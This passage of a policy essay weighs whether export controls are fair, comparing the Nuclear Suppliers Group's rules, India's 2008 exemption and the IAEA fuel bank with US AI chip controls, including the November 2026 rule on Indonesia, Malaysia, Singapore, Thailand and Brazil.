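Suppliers sometimes argue that export controls increase trade by reassuring sellers. Maletta and colleagues cite a 2024 study of trade data by Pryor and Preble, which found that countries adopting these controls take a larger part in the trade in high-technology and dual-use goods, as exporters and as importers. Officials in states that recently adopted controls also told interviewers that their trade had grown.

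The explanation may be partly right. An American firm can ship a sensitive machine to Manila with more confidence if the Philippine government would stop the buyer from sending it on.

However, trade could have led to the law instead. A country whose electronics industry is growing has more sensitive goods to control, more foreign partners asking it to control them, and more money to pay licensing officers. Or something else, such as a government's decision to court foreign investors, might have led to both. The officials' reports don't settle this, because they come from the people who introduced the controls.

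The finding also concerns a country's controls on its own exports. A country could gain from a good licensing office while losing from other countries' refusals. The correlation is a reason for Indonesia to adopt the NSG's lists, but it doesn't measure how much Indonesia would gain if suppliers relaxed them.

### How the world's AI computing power is spread

Computing power for AI is much more concentrated than nuclear power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI systems. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance, and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough, because the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of such capacity worldwide and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs. University of Oxford researchers found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, the *New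 York Times* reported in June 2025.

Export controls can't explain most of this pattern. Until November 2026, American rules let most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil import advanced chips without a licence, yet those countries had only a small share of the world's computing power. Ten thousand H200 chips cost something like $300 million and, with cooling, need perhaps 14 megawatts of steady electricity. Their owner also needs engineers to run them and enough paying customers to keep them busy. A shortage of any of these can leave a country without a large AI data centre, even if American rules allow it to buy the chips.

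Malaysia and Indonesia were both free of country-wide licensing for the same period, but Malaysia attracted far more data centres for its size. The difference must come from other things, such as land, power, government policy and nearness to Singapore. Brazil has plenty of electricity, which suggests that electricity alone isn't enough.

China is the clearest case where controls mattered. It has money, engineers, enormous demand, and more than twice the electricity generation of the United States. Without the controls, its share would almost certainly be larger. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are probably a milder case. Both could pay for chips and power them, but they have needed American licences since 2023. For most poorer countries, the licence would become the main obstacle only after they had overcome several others.

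Controls may account for more of the gap in future than they did in 2025, because the rule of November 2026 extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are among the developing economies most able to use large numbers of chips. The stated reason for the extension was a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

Counts by location also don't show who uses the chips. Tang describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A chip in a Malaysian data centre counts towards Malaysia's total even if only Chinese customers use it. Kenya's total, meanwhile, leaves out any American servers that Kenyan start-ups rent. Renting works well instead of owning for many civilian purposes, although the user can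 lose access suddenly.

### Chinese developers and domestic chips

American controls, and later Beijing, gave Chinese companies reasons to buy Chinese processors. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He was arguing for looser controls at the time, but Nvidia had little reason to exaggerate its losses to investors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips dominated the market by August 2026.

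Not all the companies switched willingly. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that, with official encouragement, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. It kept Huawei's for running the finished model, which is less demanding. This suggests that the controls delayed DeepSeek, but also that Chinese chips could already replace American ones for part of the work.

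The months after the January 2026 rule are better evidence of who was withholding what. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing began licensing a few imports in August. James reports that most of each company's American allowance, up to about 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland.

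By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced that it had stopped shipping them. The company gave no reason and did not rule out resuming shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

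By late 2026, the Chinese government was therefore a bigger obstacle to Chinese buyers of the H200 than the American government was. This weakens Beijing's complaint that Washington keeps the chip from Chinese industry, but not its complaint about newer and faster chips, which the United States still refuses to sell to China. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. Its caution is understandable, because a company that builds its data centres around the H200 could lose its supply the next time Washington changes the rules.

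A protected home market gives Chinese chipmakers the customers and income they need to improve. If they succeed, buyers in Brazil or Indonesia could eventually turn to a second supplier. The chipmakers seem unlikely to export large volumes soon, because Chinese companies can't yet get enough computing power for themselves.

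## Is the sorting of countries discriminatory?

A supplier that refuses very few sales can still discriminate in which countries it refuses. The Non-Aligned Movement and China call the controls discriminatory, and the suppliers deny it, but nobody thinks suppliers should treat every buyer alike. Unequal treatment is discrimination only when no difference relevant to the rule's purpose justifies it. Norway and North Korea differ in a way that matters to the purpose of a nuclear export rule, so a supplier may sell to one and refuse the other.

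Three tests help to decide whether a difference is relevant:

- Has the supplier stated its criterion, and does the criterion have a clear connection to the risk that the control is supposed to reduce?
- Does the supplier treat like cases alike, even when one of them is a friend?
- Can a country improve its standing by changing its conduct?

A rule can sort countries by something other than their conduct without being unfair. Suppliers may reasonably watch a port more closely because it is next to an embargoed country, even though the port can't move. But if a country removes the cause of suspicion and stays on the list, the supplier probably had another reason for listing it.

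The NPT's division of states does badly on these tests. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The date is clear, but it has little to do with how dangerous a state is, and nothing a country does later can change its category. The treaty's parties did at least agree to this division when they joined, but suppliers can't cite that agreement to justify distinctions they drew afterwards.

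### India's exemption from the safeguards rule

The NSG's 1992 rule passes all three tests. It made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply, which bears directly on the risk of a secret weapons programme. It applied to every non-nuclear-weapon state, and excluded states could qualify later. South Africa had secretly built nuclear bombs, but it dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and joined the NSG in 1995.

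In September 2008 the group exempted India from the rule at the request of the United States, which had agreed in 2005 to open nuclear trade with India. India had promised several things in return:

- to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards
- to conclude an additional protocol
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
- to sell no enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries without it
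- to bring its export controls into line with the group's.

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree. India decided for itself which plants were civilian, and its plan put 14 of 22 power reactors under safeguards, leaving out the other eight and the rest of the military programme. Critics also pointed out that India was short of uranium, so importing fuel for its civilian reactors could let it keep more of its own for bombs.

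The best defence of the exemption is that India was not going to disarm, so safeguards on 14 reactors were better than safeguards on fewer. India had also not passed its technology on to other countries' weapons programmes. Both reasons concern proliferation, and a supplier could have turned them into a general rule for states outside the treaty. Israel had circulated a proposal for general criteria in 2007. The group instead exempted India by name, so no other country could qualify by doing what India had done.

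Comparing India with the NPT's own members is more awkward for the suppliers. Egypt gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, accepted inspection of all its nuclear material and in return could buy civilian technology. India gained much of the same access while keeping its weapons. Egypt lost no access, but the group had relaxed its conditions for a state that had refused to meet them. In 2011 the group withdrew part of the concession by making NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. India objected because it thought it had been promised more.

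### Pakistan's complaint of double standards

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India. Like India, it is outside the NPT and has a military programme that the IAEA doesn't inspect, while its civilian power reactors are under safeguards. Pakistan has therefore asked for a "criteria-based" approach that would apply the same conditions to every state outside the treaty.

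In 2008, a supplier that considered only the risk of diversion would have been right to trust India more than Pakistan. Four years earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan's government said it had not known of the sales and then pardoned him.

That difference shrinks with time. Pakistan passed an export control law in 2004 and has since declared that it will follow the NSG's guidelines. But the members have never told it how many years of a clean record, or which further safeguards, it would need for an exemption. So Pakistan has a weak case that the group should have exempted it alongside India, but a much stronger one that the group gave it no way to earn the same treatment.

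Another argument against the exemption is that some members hoped to sell nuclear equipment to India, whose market is much larger than Pakistan's. A neutral rule about export records would have suited India just as well in 2008 and been easier to defend.

Pakistan still got reactors from China, which made the disputed claim that an earlier agreement allowed the sales. Both countries thus got an exception through a powerful partner, but the group consented only to India's.

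### Two membership bids and no agreed test

India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in May 2016. The group considers whether an applicant belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or an equivalent treaty, but does not strictly require it. India points out that France helped found the group but did not join the NPT until 1992. The precedent is imperfect because France could join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, whereas India would have to give up its weapons.

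In late 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had recently chaired the group, circulated a draft list of nine commitments for applicants outside the treaty. The commitments closely resembled the promises India had made in 2008. The draft also proposed an understanding that whichever country joined first would not veto the other, to address fears that it would.

China wants the members to agree on a common standard for all states outside the NPT before they consider India's or Pakistan's application. Equal treatment of like cases seems to require this. The lack of a standard also suits China, because it keeps out India, a rival, and spares Pakistan the embarrassment of seeing India admitted alone. Ten years later, the members have agreed on no standard and admitted neither country.

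Grossi's draft shows why a common standard may not settle the dispute. A list of conditions can formally apply to every applicant even if only one meets them. To treat Pakistan fairly, the members would have to choose conditions because they bear on proliferation and then admit any applicant that met them, even one they had hoped to keep out.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to sorting all the world's chip buyers in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Shivam Kumar's article on Völkerrechtsblog describes its three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies were to get advanced chips freely. Twenty-three countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, faced a presumption of refusal. Every other country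 was in a middle tier with a quota.

A government in the middle tier could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States to align its export controls with American security standards. This rewarded conduct relevant to smuggling, but the United States set the standards and alone decided whether a government had met them.

The rule did worse at treating similar countries alike. Spain and Italy were in the top tier, while Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier. All four belong to NATO and the European Union, and they apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports. Washington may have had intelligence about particular companies, but it's hard to see what made Portugal as a whole a greater risk than Spain. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025.

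### What the rule of November 2026 requires

The United States returned to sorting countries on 16 November 2026, with a shorter list. A new Bureau of Industry and Security rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between companies within one of those countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the rule also restores licence requirements for three older groups of countries that the United States already treated as security concerns.

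Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor there can't.

The new rule also affects chip designers in the listed countries. When a foundry makes an advanced chip for a designer, American rules presume the chip is a restricted data-centre processor unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. The new rule leaves designers in countries that need a licence with fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Malaysian start-up could have trouble getting its own design made in Taiwan, even if it never buys a chip from Nvidia.

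The rule's other main restriction concerns remote access. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country without owning a chip. American controls didn't forbid this because BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

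Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is an aggregate processing performance of 12 million, in the unit BIS uses to rate chips, or roughly that of 760 Nvidia H200 processors. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer later, and one that was already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Officials decide case by case. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

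This restriction treats countries more evenly than the list of five does, because a data centre in Japan or Germany needs the same licence as one in Thailand. It sorts customers by where their parent company is headquartered. This criterion is still blunt within China, since it treats a drug company like a military contractor, and its defence depends on the argument from military-civil fusion. The rule's summary mentions only overseas data centres. A data centre in Texas could apparently keep renting the same chips to the same Chinese company, perhaps because American officials can monitor it more easily.

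### How the five governments responded

None of the five governments answered with an accusation of discrimination. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and Indonesia had delivered the movement's complaint about export controls in New York that May. Their first responses were much more practical:

- Singapore's digital and trade ministries issued a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access", as reported by Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.
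- Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, called the country "prepared". She did not want Thailand to become a hub for sending chips on to China and promised closer scrutiny of data centres, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.
- Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their operations and investment.
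- Malaysia's trade ministry had announced three days before the rule that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country, and whether they had done so lawfully.
- Brazil's government was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

These governments have good reasons to be polite even if they feel wronged. They want the chips, and under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" risk import restrictions and further licence requirements. Singapore did complain about one aspect of American conduct. Ng reports that its home affairs ministry had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with its own investigations into chip servers, and had received little.

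Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points out that the US rule on chip sales to Brazil, though not an embargo, could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the data centres it is trying to attract through a programme called Redata. The other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group trust Brazil with a veto over nuclear export guidelines, yet Washington now wants to check its purchases of processors. The two judgements can be consistent, because a country may guard its nuclear equipment well and have little experience of chip smuggling. But a record of responsible conduct in one field evidently doesn't carry over to the other.

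### Does the list follow diversion risk?

Washington says it chose the five because buyers there may pass chips on to China. That criterion is relevant and has nothing to do with a country's politics. The list partly supports this claim. Thailand is an American treaty ally, Singapore regularly hosts American warships, and the United States designated Brazil a major non-NATO ally in 2019. If Washington had only wanted to punish countries for keeping their distance from it, it would have been unlikely to start with these three. Membership of the Non-Aligned Movement can't be the criterion either, because most of its roughly 120 members are not on the list.

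Evidence from the region also gives licensing officers reason to be cautious. According to Ang, the Singapore company Megaspeed allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary at the FBI's request found unused server racks with the processors missing. This one case involves Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia.

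But Washington has not shown how it measured the risk. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) observes that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence. Some of that evidence may be secret for good reasons, such as protecting an investigation. BIS could still publish the kind of evidence that counts, such as unexplained gaps between a country's chip imports and its data-centre capacity, without naming informants.

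The rule's authorship adds to the doubt. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS licenses these exports and investigates smuggling. It may well have supplied the evidence, but the public has less reason than usual to assume that licensing specialists chose the five countries.

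Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain. Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*, notes that no other Latin American country is on the list. No Brazilian case on the scale of Megaspeed seems to be public. The worry could be a Chinese tenant, since TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance develops AI models, has planned a large data centre in the state of Ceará. If so, the licence for remote access would already deal with most of the problem without burdening Brazilian universities.

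Some countries off the list have had similar problems:

- India: Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai had shipped more than a thousand servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Russia.
- Japan: the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that the Chinese company Tencent was using Nvidia's newest processors through a data centre in Osaka. This was lawful at the time, but so was the same business in Malaysia.

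These examples don't prove that Washington is favouring its friends. The new remote-access licence also covers Osaka, and the reported Indian shipments were worth about $300 million, a small fraction of what Megaspeed allegedly moved. A difference of that size could justify listing Singapore and not India, but it doesn't help explain why Brazil is listed and India isn't. Unless Washington publishes a measure of risk, outsiders can't tell whether it has treated similar cases alike.

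The exemption for American companies raises the same problem. A Japanese bank needs a licence to buy chips for Singapore but not for Osaka, whereas an American bank needs none in either city. One relevant difference is that American courts can punish an American parent company more easily. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and the press release lists the global adoption of American technology among Washington's aims. The Republican chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule partly because it would help protect America's lead in AI, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A narrower exemption could have covered any company that reported its customers and let American officials inspect its racks, whatever its nationality.

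A list of countries also burdens honest buyers because of dishonest ones in the same country. Licensing is milder than a ban because each applicant can try to show that it will keep its chips. But an honest buyer still loses months that its competitors elsewhere don't. Better enforcement against particular companies might have caught much of the smuggling.

### How a country could leave the list

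According to its summary, the rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The summary mentions no procedure for removing one. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. A government could submit a comment arguing that it doesn't belong on the list, but it wouldn't know which evidence to answer.

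Washington has made clearer what it threatens to punish than what it would reward. A government that tolerates evasion can expect worse treatment. Malaysia introduced permits for the export and transshipment of American AI chips in July 2025, and Indonesia raided a suspected smuggler's office at American request, yet both countries are on the list. Washington might reply that these steps came late or that officials enforced them poorly, and it might be right. If so, it should be able to tell Malaysia what adequate enforcement would require, such as regular inspections of data centres or a register of every large shipment.

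Singapore may negotiate its way out. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that on 18 November the two countries agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued trusted access to American technology. If the talks produce published conditions that Indonesia and Brazil can also meet, they will create the way out that the rule lacks. A private exemption would repeat the NSG's mistake with India, because a rich trading centre with good access to American officials would get terms that other countries couldn't earn by the same conduct.

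### Kumar's argument about sorted states

Kumar published his article in June 2026, five months before the new list. He sets aside whether the controls are good policy and asks what happens when one state sorts all the others by access to a basic technology. He says a middle-tier country had no right to an explanation, no appeal and no international forum where it could contest its classification. BIS had invited comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, but he doubts that foreign governments could have used them to challenge its premises. He also says the tiers closely matched countries' alignment with the United States. Companies in the middle tier, he argues, could not remove the legal uncertainty by complying with the rules, because Washington kept changing them.

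Kumar's example had a weakness, since BIS had abandoned the tiers a year earlier without ever applying them. His argument applies better to the rule of November 2026, which is in force and for which the five governments have no published reasoning to challenge. A company refused a licence can appeal to BIS, but Brazil cannot use that process to challenge its place on the list. Kumar goes too far in saying there is no forum, since Brazil could at least complain to the World Trade Organization.

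Kumar also argues, less convincingly, that the tiers undermine the sovereign equality of states, a principle of the UN Charter. Equal sovereignty means that no state has legal authority over another. It has never required a state to trade with all others on the same terms, and Brazil doesn't do so. The foreign direct product rule is in tension with the principle because it governs sales by foreign companies outside the United States, but that tension would remain even if Washington treated every country identically.

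Kumar complains that Washington sorted countries without their consent, but he concedes that the fairer standards he wants "would themselves constitute a new sorting system". He still prefers such a system to the present arrangement.

The concession weakens his case less than he seems to think. If discrimination means unequal treatment without a relevant difference, sorting countries is not discriminatory in itself, and a system with fair criteria would end the discrimination rather than lessen it. His worry that technologically strong states would shape the criteria is harder to answer. Suppliers could, for example, require every country that imports advanced chips to employ trained inspectors and keep a register of large shipments. The requirement would be public and any country could in principle meet it, but Singapore could do so within months, while Malawi might need years unless the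 suppliers paid for the training.

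## Does calling control a responsibility make it more legitimate?

Fair criteria would answer much of the charge of discrimination, but an excluded state could still question whether suppliers can legitimately apply them. If a supplier calls its control a responsibility but changes nothing about how it grants licences, the excluded state has no new reason to accept that control. It gains one only if the supplier takes on duties that others can hold it to.

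### When a state has reason to accept a rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish an institution's right to rule from the widespread belief that it has that right. Malaysia might obey an American chip rule only because it fears losing its supply, with no reason to think Washington was entitled to make the rule. It might also reject a rule it has good reason to accept.

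A legitimate institution gives those under it what the two authors call a content-independent reason to comply, one that holds even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. A Malaysian customs officer acts on such a reason when she stops a crate of smuggled chips even though her government thinks Washington should have licensed the sale. This matters to suppliers because fear of punishment works less well, since it depends on someone finding out.

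Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard than justice, since governments disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions in the meantime. They would ask five things of an institution:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it.
- It does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
- It provides benefits that people could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would provide much greater ones.
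- Its conduct broadly matches its stated goals and procedures.
- It gives outsiders the information to check all this, justifies its main decisions in public, and lets them challenge the terms on which it is accountable.

The standard was meant for bodies that many states created together, such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. BIS is an agency of one government, so the standard does not clearly apply to it. But a rule that governs a Taiwanese foundry's sales to Malaysia functions like an international rule, with less consent behind it.

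The Nuclear Suppliers Group does fairly well on benefits, and refusing to sell a machine tool seldom threatens anyone's basic rights. Its conduct is a bigger problem. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the IMF relaxed its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons, and the NSG's exemption for India looks much the same. The group publishes its guidelines but not how often its members refuse a sale. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, and whose buyer may reasonably assume the worst. They accept that some secrecy is justified, and the NSG has good reason to hide the details of smuggling cases, but publishing a yearly total of refusals wouldn't help smugglers.

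The chip controls do worse. Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies, had no say in the rule that put them on Washington's list in November 2026, and Washington has not published how it measured their risk. The controls may well keep capable processors from the Chinese army, but the United States and its allies get most of that benefit.

### Fairness and the willingness to help

*Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Tannenwald, 2013) makes the best-known argument in nuclear politics that fairness affects how states behave. Tannenwald uses "legitimacy" for the belief that a rule is proper and that states ought to obey it. She argues that states can believe this of an unequal rule if the inequality has a principled basis. Under the NPT, that basis was the promise that the five nuclear powers would disarm at some date, however distant. Many states without nuclear weapons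 now think the treaty preserves the nuclear powers' position instead.

Tannenwald answers sceptics who think governments decide about nuclear weapons on security grounds and use talk of unfairness as cover. She points out that states with no interest in nuclear weapons also complain of unfairness, and that they refuse new obligations, such as stronger inspections, because they find them unfair. After the NSG exempted India, Pakistan cited the exemption as its reason for blocking talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

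Tannenwald's evidence that the grievance is sincere is stronger than her evidence that removing it would change any government's policy. She concedes that security and economic interests may explain some of the refusals. Declining an additional protocol would save Brazil trouble whatever it thought about disarmament, and Pakistan had its own reasons to want more bomb material. Still, a sense of unfairness gives governments one more reason not to help.

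Her requirement of a principled basis is also hard on the chip controls, which include no promise that the inequality will ever end.

### The NSG as a provider of public goods

The NSG has already tried to present itself this way. Maletta and colleagues describe a gradual shift from mainly serving its own members to offering every state guidelines, advice and outreach. Its chairs visit governments outside the group, and its website has explanatory material in five of the six official UN languages. By 2015, fifteen of the countries it had approached had fully aligned their export controls with its guidelines and lists.

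Opposition in the General Assembly still grew. China's resolution on peaceful uses received 78 votes in favour in 2021 and 105 in 2024. This is weak evidence that the approach failed, because unrelated grievances and better attendance also raised the total. Nobody can say how many governments would have voted yes if the NSG had done no outreach.

The spread of the group's lists is equally weak evidence that the approach succeeded, because a government might copy them just to comply with Resolution 1540, whatever it thinks of the group.

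The NSG also changed what it gave excluded states, but its obligations to them stayed the same. A buyer refused a machine tool in 2024 had no more right to a reason or a review than one refused in 2004. Because the NSG never took on real duties to excluded states, the votes can't show how those states would respond to a supplier regime that did.

### Guaranteed reactor fuel

Suppliers came closer to taking on a duty when they offered to guarantee reactor fuel. A country that fears losing its supply for political reasons has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, with the risk that brings. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for an arrangement that would guarantee countries fuel and so limit the number of plants. About a dozen proposals followed within four years, according to Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official.

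Two of them reached the agency's 35-member board. Russia offered to keep 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, which the IAEA could pass on to countries whose supply had failed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million in 2006 towards a fuel bank that the IAEA itself would own, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million, which they did.

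The IAEA board approved the Russian fuel bank plan in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Brazil and six members of the Non-Aligned Movement (Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela). Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* reports that, according to a diplomat, the states withholding support feared the arrangement could "erode their Article 4 rights", although the resolution stated that it would not affect those rights.

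An offer of fuel could look like a threat because some of its early supporters had wanted recipients to give up enrichment in exchange, as Horner recounts in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. Later versions dropped the condition, but critics suspected that suppliers would still use guaranteed fuel as an argument against new enrichment plants. Tannenwald writes that the offer looked to them like the "haves" pulling up the drawbridge behind them.

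They had some reason for suspicion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative openly promoted the bank as an alternative to enrichment. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates also promised the United States that it would never enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and non-proliferation advocates began to call that agreement the "gold standard" for other countries.

The IAEA tried to meet the objection in the plan for its own fuel bank, published in November 2010, which specified that a right to the fuel "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle. The board approved the plan that December by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent.

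The list of votes shows only a modest change of mind. Three of the eight opponents from 2009 had left the board. Of the other five, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained and Pakistan stayed away. India and Kenya moved from abstaining to voting yes, though India said it wanted to take part as a supplier. The new wording may have softened the opposition, but so may American lobbying and the longer time for discussion.

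In May 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement was still urging caution about fuel guarantees and insisting on every state's "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle". The concern extends beyond Washington's critics. South Korea voted for both plans and co-sponsored the second, yet in 2013 it was pressing the United States to let it enrich and reprocess. Tannenwald reports that South Korean leaders thought it deeply unfair that Japan was allowed to do both.

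The uranium bank is a better model of a trust than anything that exists for chips. A country can draw on it if a disruption has cut off its fuel, it can't buy more elsewhere, it complies with full-scope safeguards and it pays the cost of replacing what it takes. Rauf considers the full conditions stricter than any national export control or the NSG's guidelines, but they are public and an international agency applies them. Some supplier states wanted a right to approve each delivery of uranium they had sold to the bank. The agency's staff objected because a supplier with a veto could block the deliveries the bank was meant to guarantee.

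The guarantee is still narrow. The bank's 90 tonnes would refuel about three reactors once. Few countries can turn the uranium into fuel rods, and a recipient has no assurance that one of them will do so, as the news site Trend pointed out in 2010.

The bank opened in Kazakhstan in December 2019. *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, in The Astana Times, later reported that nobody had requested any of its uranium. Its founders intended it as insurance and the commercial market has kept working, so the lack of requests doesn't mean the bank has failed. Nor does it show that the bank persuaded any country to do without an enrichment plant.

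Many of the wary states had good reason to accept the bank, which took nothing from them and protected them against a cut-off. They distrusted it because they expected suppliers to ask for something more later. Chip suppliers should expect the same reaction if they offer computing time to countries they won't sell chips to. A buyer is more likely to trust such an offer if it can still apply to buy chips and is free to develop its own.

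### What changed when Wassenaar replaced CoCom

The Western allies set up CoCom in 1949. It met privately in Paris, had 17 members by the end, and gave the states it targeted no part in its decisions. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country often needed the consent of all the others, so the United States could block a French or Japanese sale. Some controlled goods still got through. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines suited to making quieter submarine propellers.

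CoCom closed in 1994, and Wassenaar began work two years later. Russia, Poland and Hungary, all former CoCom targets, joined at the start. Völkerrechtsblog treats Wassenaar as a precedent for reforming chip controls.

The suppliers gave up their veto over one another's sales, so each Wassenaar member decides its own licences and may approve a sale that another has refused. They also gave Russia a veto over the control lists.

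Excluded states gained less than the comparison suggests. A country normally has to produce or export arms or sensitive industrial goods to join Wassenaar, so states that only buy them are still excluded. Opening a supplier regime also does little for buyers if the most powerful supplier can act outside it, as the United States did when it restricted chip exports to China.

The timing also limits the precedent. The allies opened their controls after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when they had much less to fear from the states they let in. Washington would find it harder to make a similar concession to China during their rivalry. Opening the controls to Malaysia, Brazil or Kenya, which threaten nobody, would be a more realistic aim.

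### An invented case: 10,000 chips for Malaysia

This case is invented, but the rules are real. A public data centre near Kuala Lumpur orders 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, worth roughly $300 million. It will use most of them for hospitals, universities and weather forecasting, and plans to rent a fifth to private companies. Under the rule of November 2026, the American exporter applies to BIS for a licence. BIS refuses, citing a risk that the chips will be diverted to China.

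If Washington has only a privilege to refuse, the data centre cannot demand anything from anyone. American law lets the exporter appeal to BIS, but BIS does not owe anyone in Malaysia that appeal. The centre may try to get Chinese processors, or rent computing power from an American cloud company, which can bring the same chips into Malaysia without a licence. The Malaysian government could offer Washington a trade concession in return for the chips. This might work, but it would not make diversion less likely.

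Suppose instead that the United States has a duty to prevent harm. It would owe this duty to those whom diverted chips would endanger, such as the Philippines, whose ships regularly face the Chinese coast guard. The Philippine government could demand that Washington refuse any buyer likely to pass chips to the Chinese army. It could also ask why an American-owned data centre in Malaysia needs no licence if thieves could empty its racks just as easily. The public data centre could raise the same point, but if it won the argument, Washington would restrict its competitor and still not let the centre buy chips. Even if BIS had refused the sale to help American cloud companies, this duty would give the centre no grounds for complaint.

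If BIS has a duty to answer, Malaysia and the data centre can directly demand to know which published criterion the application failed, see at least a summary of the evidence, and reply to it. BIS might explain that it is worried about the 2,000 chips for rent, which is more than twice the number at which the American rules on remote access for Chinese companies begin to apply. The centre could then drop the rental plan, register every chip's serial number and let inspectors count the racks. If BIS still refused, it would have to explain why those steps weren't enough, and an independent reviewer could check the explanation. The centre might still get no chips, but it would know what to change before it applied again.

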